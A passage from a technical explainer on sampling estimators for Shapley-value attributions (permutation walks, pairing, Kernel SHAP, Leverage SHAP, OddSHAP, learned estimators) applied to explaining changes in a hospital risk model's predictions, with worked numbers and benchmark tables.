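For the patient whose risk rose from 19 to 31, heart rate gets 6 points if it switches before lactate and 8 if it switches after. Suppose 13 of 25 random orders put heart rate first. The estimated contribution of heart rate is then (13 × 6 + 12 × 8)/25 = 6.96, and that of lactate is 5.04. The exact values are 7 and 5. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.20, and halving it would take about four times as many random orders.

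The standard error formula can be badly wrong when an input matters only in a small share of the orders. For example, suppose a model multiplies ten inputs that all rise from 0 to 1. Each input has a Shapley value of 0.1, because it contributes 1 in the orders where it switches last and 0 in all the others. In a sample of 25 random orders, there is a 7% chance that a given input never comes last. Its estimated contribution and standard error are then both 0.

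### Pairing a walk with its reverse

Following each random order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. In the patient example, one order and its reverse give the exact values, 7 and 5. The previous section explained why the result is exact whenever inputs interact only in pairs, and Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove it formally in *Shapley Values*.

They also prove that, even in models with larger interactions, any single walk gives each group of changed inputs the right total if the groups don't interact with one another. In their five-player example, the first two players interact only with each other and the other three form a second group.

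| Player | Exact value | One walk and its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| 2 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| 3 | −1.11 | −1.55 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.34 |

The errors for players 3 to 5 are large, but they cancel within the group.

Pairing a walk with its reverse can also help when three or more inputs interact. For F = xyz with all three inputs rising from 0 to 1, an input's contribution is 1 if it switches last and 0 otherwise. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TempShap* that the average contribution has a variance of 1/9 over two independent walks, compared with 1/18 over a walk and its reverse.

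More generally, they show that pairing reduces the variance for the same number of runs if the amounts an input gets on a walk and on its reverse are negatively correlated. They tested this on forecasting models, treating every reading in the input window as a player. One weather dataset had 336 players, from 14 measurements over 24 hours. They divided the forecast's squared error among the players. For a linear model, this error involves only pairwise interactions, and one pair of walks was enough to match an estimate from many model runs, as the theory predicts. The gains varied for nonlinear models and were small for a transformer that forecast exchange rates.

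The two walks in a pair aren't independent, so the analyst should average each pair first and then apply the standard error formula to the pair averages. In the patient example, every pair averages exactly 7 for heart rate, which gives the correct standard error of 0.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP samples separate hybrids instead of whole walks, and fits a regression to their worths. It looks for contributions φ₁, …, φₖ such that the worth of each coalition is as close as possible to the sum of its members' contributions. It minimises

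Σ_S π(S) × [ v(S) − Σ φᵢ over the members i of S ]²

subject to the constraint that all the contributions sum to Δ. The weight, or kernel, is

π(S) = (k − 1) / [ C(k, |S|) × |S| × (k − |S|) ]

where C(k, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula would give the empty and full coalitions infinite weight. As Sarpong and Commey explain, Kernel SHAP handles these two as hard constraints, which is how efficiency enters the calculation.

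In the patient example, the regression fits only two hybrids, with worths of 6 for heart rate and 4 for lactate. Without the constraint, the best contributions would be 6 and 4. The constraint requires a total of 12, and because the two hybrids have equal weight, the best fit splits the missing 2 points equally, giving contributions of 7 and 5. With this kernel, a regression over all the hybrids gives the exact Shapley values for any number of inputs.

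In practice the analyst fits the regression to a random sample of hybrids, usually drawn with probabilities proportional to the kernel. The analyst can choose any number of model runs large enough to determine the contributions, and can run the model on the hybrids in parallel. As with permutation sampling, a correct total is not evidence that the individual contributions are accurate, because the constraint guarantees the total.

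Mayer and Wüthrich compared the two methods, both with pairing, on a simulated game with ten players. Permutation sampling had smaller errors for the same number of samples. But each of its samples is a pair of walks, which they count as 20 model runs, while a Kernel SHAP sample is a pair of hybrids and takes only two. Kernel SHAP was more accurate for the same number of runs.

However, Kernel SHAP doesn't guarantee the right total for groups that don't interact. In the five-player example above, it gave −0.86 for the first player after 100 random samples. That game has only 30 hybrids apart from the two ends, so running each once would have given the exact answer. The error remained because the sampling could repeat some hybrids and miss others.

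### Why complementary hybrids help

Kernel SHAP also benefits from pairing. For each hybrid in the sample, the analyst adds its complement, which swaps the old and new values. A walk and its reverse also visit complementary hybrids.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. They split the worth of each coalition into an even part, which is the average of its worth and its complement's, and an odd part, which is half the difference between them. For the patient, this gives:

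| Coalition | Worth | Even part | Odd part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Heart rate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Lactate | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Both | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the odd part, heart rate adds 7 whether it switches first (from −6 to 1) or second (from −1 to 6), and lactate always adds 5. The order no longer matters because the interaction is entirely in the even part.

The even part doesn't affect the Shapley values. As shown earlier, reversing time flips the sign of every Shapley value, but it changes an even game only by a constant. Each Shapley value of an even game therefore equals its own negative, which makes it 0. Pairing lets the regression fit the odd part separately, so the even part can't distort the contributions.

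*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that Kernel SHAP with pairing gives exactly the same contributions as a larger regression that also fits every pairwise interaction, provided the sample is big enough for the larger regression. For 20 inputs, pairing therefore gives the same contributions as adding 190 terms to the regression, without having to fit them.

*Adalina* (2026) derives a condition under which pairing reduces the error of one family of estimators, and shows that pairing can increase the error when the condition fails.

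### Leverage-score sampling

Kernel SHAP's usual sampling probabilities favour very small and very large coalitions. With 20 changed inputs, about 30% of its draws have just one input switched or just one left to switch, although only 40 such hybrids exist. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, instead sample coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores, which measure how much each row of data can influence a regression. They prove that a coalition's leverage score in this regression is 1/C(k, |S|), so their method amounts to picking a size from 1 to k − 1 at random and then a random coalition of that size. With 20 inputs, only about 11% of the draws then have one input switched or one left to switch.

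Their method, Leverage SHAP, combines this with pairing and avoids drawing the same hybrid twice. It comes with a guarantee. For a chosen accuracy ε and failure probability δ, the required number of runs grows in proportion to

k log(k/δ) + k/(εδ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error of the contributions is then at most εγ times their squared size, where γ measures the part of the game that a sum of separate contributions can't fit, relative to the part that it can. The guarantee is weak when interactions are strong, and an analyst won't usually know γ in advance. It is more useful as a reason to expect the required number of model runs to grow slowly with k than as a way to choose that number.

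Musco and Witter tested the method on eight datasets, using ensembles of 100 decision trees for which they could compute exact Shapley values. The table gives the mean squared error divided by the squared size of the true contributions, with ten model runs allowed per input.

| Dataset | Kernel SHAP | Optimised Kernel SHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (house prices) | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
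| Adult (incomes) | 0.060 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 0.054 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities (crime rates) | 0.118 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

The optimised version in the SHAP library already uses pairing and limits repeated draws. Leverage SHAP cut its error by about half on average. An error of 0.0051 means the estimates were typically off by about 7% of the overall size of the contributions, compared with 23% for plain Kernel SHAP on the same data. Much of the improvement over plain Kernel SHAP comes from pairing, which in a separate test reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size.

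### Estimators that learn the interactions

More recent estimators fit a flexible model to the sampled worths and compute the Shapley values of that model. *PolySHAP* adds interaction terms to the Kernel SHAP regression. Since pairing already covers pairwise interactions, PolySHAP improves on paired Kernel SHAP only when it includes interactions among three inputs. With 20 inputs, including all of these three-way terms brings the regression to 1,350 terms, so it needs more than 1,350 runs. In tests on 15 games with up to 20,000 runs, the three-way terms gave the best results on several datasets with up to 30 inputs. With 60 or more inputs, there were enough runs for only a few of these terms, and the gains were smaller.

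OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues built on the odd part of the game, avoids fitting so many terms. It first fits decision trees to the sampled worths to find which interactions matter. It then runs a regression with only those terms, leaving out any that belong to the even part. The next table shows the mean squared error of four estimators at roughly 100 runs per input, divided by that of Leverage SHAP, so lower is better.

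| Game | Inputs | Runs | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (film reviews) | 14 | 1,440 | 8.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 3.4 | 1 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| NHANES | 79 | 5,864 | 5.6 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 3.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

RegressionMSR also fits decision trees to the worths, then uses the remaining errors to correct the result. OddSHAP had the best average rank of the 11 estimators tested. It ranked first on the four largest of the eight games, which all had at least 60 inputs, and other methods ranked first on the four smaller ones.

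These results don't transfer directly to explaining a change. *PolySHAP*, which uses many of the same games, tested tabular data on tree models and filled in absent inputs with averages taken from the trees. Only its image and text games used a single reference. Tree models are convenient for such tests because their exact Shapley values are known, but this also makes approximation unnecessary. The ranking could differ when explaining the change in an LSTM's predictions between two consecutive hours.

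An adaptive method uses the worths already computed to choose which hybrid to run next, whereas the methods described so far choose hybrids without using any results. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive method that maintains a statistical model of all the worths and the uncertainty in each. At each step, it runs the pair of complementary hybrids that is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values the most.

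Choosing which hybrids to run also takes time. An earlier adaptive method could spend hours or even days on this step, and ShapleyOG reduces that time by a factor of up to 1,634. Rundel and colleagues found that ShapleyOG beats non-adaptive methods given the same total time when each model run takes about a tenth of a second or more, if a few thousand runs are enough. It would probably not help with a hospital model that runs in a millisecond, but it might help a lot with a slow bank forecast.

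### When the estimates miss the total

Some estimators draw a separate sample for each input, so their estimates generally don't sum to Δ. A common fix is to multiply every estimate by Δ and divide by the sum of the estimates. Rescaling can make the estimates much worse. Suppose the estimates for two inputs are 3 and −2.9, and Δ is 0.5. The estimates sum to 0.1, so rescaling multiplies them by 5 and gives 15 and −14.5, which changes them by 12 and 11.6 to correct a shortfall of 0.4.

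Rescaling can also reverse every sign. Suppose the prediction rose by 0.5 and the estimated contributions are 3 and −3.1. The estimates sum to −0.1, so the scaling factor is −5 and the contributions become −15 and 15.5. A doctor would see the input that raised the risk listed as lowering it. If the estimates sum to 0, rescaling is impossible.

Spreading the shortfall evenly is much safer. In the first example, each input gets an extra 0.2, which gives 3.2 and −2.7. Of all the corrections that restore the total, this one has the smallest sum of squared changes. But it gives credit to inputs that the model ignores. If the estimates have independent errors, it is better to divide the shortfall in proportion to their squared standard errors. With standard errors of 0.3 and 0.1, the first input would get 0.36 of the 0.4 shortfall and the second would get 0.04. An ignored input has a standard error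 of 0, so its contribution would stay at 0.

Any correction hides the shortfall, which is one of the few direct signs of sampling error. The analyst should record the shortfall before correcting it, and draw more samples if it is large compared with the contributions.

Kim and colleagues include the multiplying step in DeltaSHAP, but it has no effect unless D, the difference that DeltaSHAP explains, is 0. All the features share the same 25 walks, so the estimates already sum to D and the factor is D/D = 1. When D is 0, the formula divides zero by zero, even if the walks gave good estimates such as +5 and −5. Leaving the step out would avoid this problem.

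### Learned estimators

A hospital that explains thousands of predictions a day could train a neural network to produce the contributions directly, as in FastSHAP (Jethani et al., 2022). The network learns from many inputs and random coalitions to minimise the same weighted error as Kernel SHAP. Once trained, it explains a new prediction in a single pass, without running the original model on any hybrids. If the contributions don't add up to the right total, the difference can be spread evenly across them.

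The network would need both the earlier and the later input to explain changes by the direct method, because each pair defines a different game. The hospital would also have to retrain the network whenever it retrained the original model. A simpler option is to train the network on single predictions with a fixed reference and subtract its outputs, but the result has all the properties of subtraction, including that unchanged inputs can receive credit.

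The network also introduces error. Its training amortises the computation of explanations, spreading it over many cases, and the result for a particular case can be less accurate than a calculation made for that case alone. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) discusses this amortisation error for another kind of network, which fills in absent inputs from data. A single network of that kind must approximate the conditional distributions for every possible coalition, and its mistakes bias the Shapley values.

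Unlike sampling error, this error doesn't shrink with more runs at the time of the explanation, and a single pass gives no standard error. It is probably largest for patients unlike those in the training data, and these may well be the patients who set off alerts. The hospital can estimate the error by computing exact or carefully sampled contributions for a random set of past cases, and checking sharp rises separately. Where a learned estimate isn't accurate enough, a few real model runs can correct it, as they do for the decision trees in RegressionMSR. On the crime data in the OddSHAP tests, a fitted proxy without such a correction had a mean squared error of 5.3, compared with 0.56 for RegressionMSR.

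### Choosing a budget for live predictions

When a monitor explains a new prediction every hour, the number of changed inputs varies, so a fixed number of walks will be too many in some hours and too few in others. It is better to run the exact calculation when few inputs have changed, and otherwise to set a target accuracy and run as many walks as it requires.

Mei and Lin suggest sampling until every standard error is below a threshold set in advance. Suppose a doctor wants each contribution to be within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. Twenty inputs have changed, and in a trial of 25 walks the most variable input has a standard deviation of 3 points between walks. The required number of walks is (1.96 × 3 / 0.5)², or about 139. That takes 139 × 19 = 2,641 runs, which is under three seconds at a millisecond per run. A tolerance of 0.05 points would take a hundred times as long,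 and few doctors would need that precision.

With 20 inputs, the true value of one contribution will, on average, fall outside its 95% margin, so a display that highlights the largest contributions may need a stricter threshold. A minimum number of walks is also sensible, because the first few can agree by chance when an interaction is rare. In the DeltaSHAP ablation, a single order scored almost as well as 25, but the test measured rankings rather than the size of each contribution, so it does not justify using fewer walks.

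The random seed, the number that determines which orders the software draws, should be fixed so that the same prediction always gets the same explanation. Otherwise a doctor who reopens a chart could see different contributions for the same hour. Fixing the seed makes the sampling error repeatable but does not reduce it. Mei and Lin also advise keeping a record of the sampled orders for auditors.

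Using the same seed every hour can repeat the same sampling error. If the sampled orders put heart rate before lactate too often, heart rate will get too little credit every time the two interact in the same way. An error of 0.2 points an hour could then add up to 4.8 points over a day. With fresh orders each hour, errors of that size would partly cancel and typically add up to about 1 point. Deriving the seed from the patient's record number and the prediction time gives fresh orders each hour and keeps every explanation reproducible.

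Storing the prediction for each hybrid saves model runs when several walks visit the same hybrid. With 6 changed inputs, 25 random walks make 125 visits to hybrids but reach only about 51 different ones on average, so reusing stored predictions cuts the number of runs by almost 60%. With 20 changed inputs the saving is only about 5%, because two random walks rarely visit the same hybrid except near the ends. If the model predicts several outcomes at once, such as the risk of sepsis and the risk of death, the same runs can be used to explain all of them.

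The monitor can reuse little of its computation from one hour to the next. The later prediction becomes the next hour's earlier prediction, so the monitor computes it only once. But a hybrid of the values from 2 and 3 o'clock is generally no use for explaining the change from 3 to 4 o'clock, so the software can delete it after finishing the explanation.
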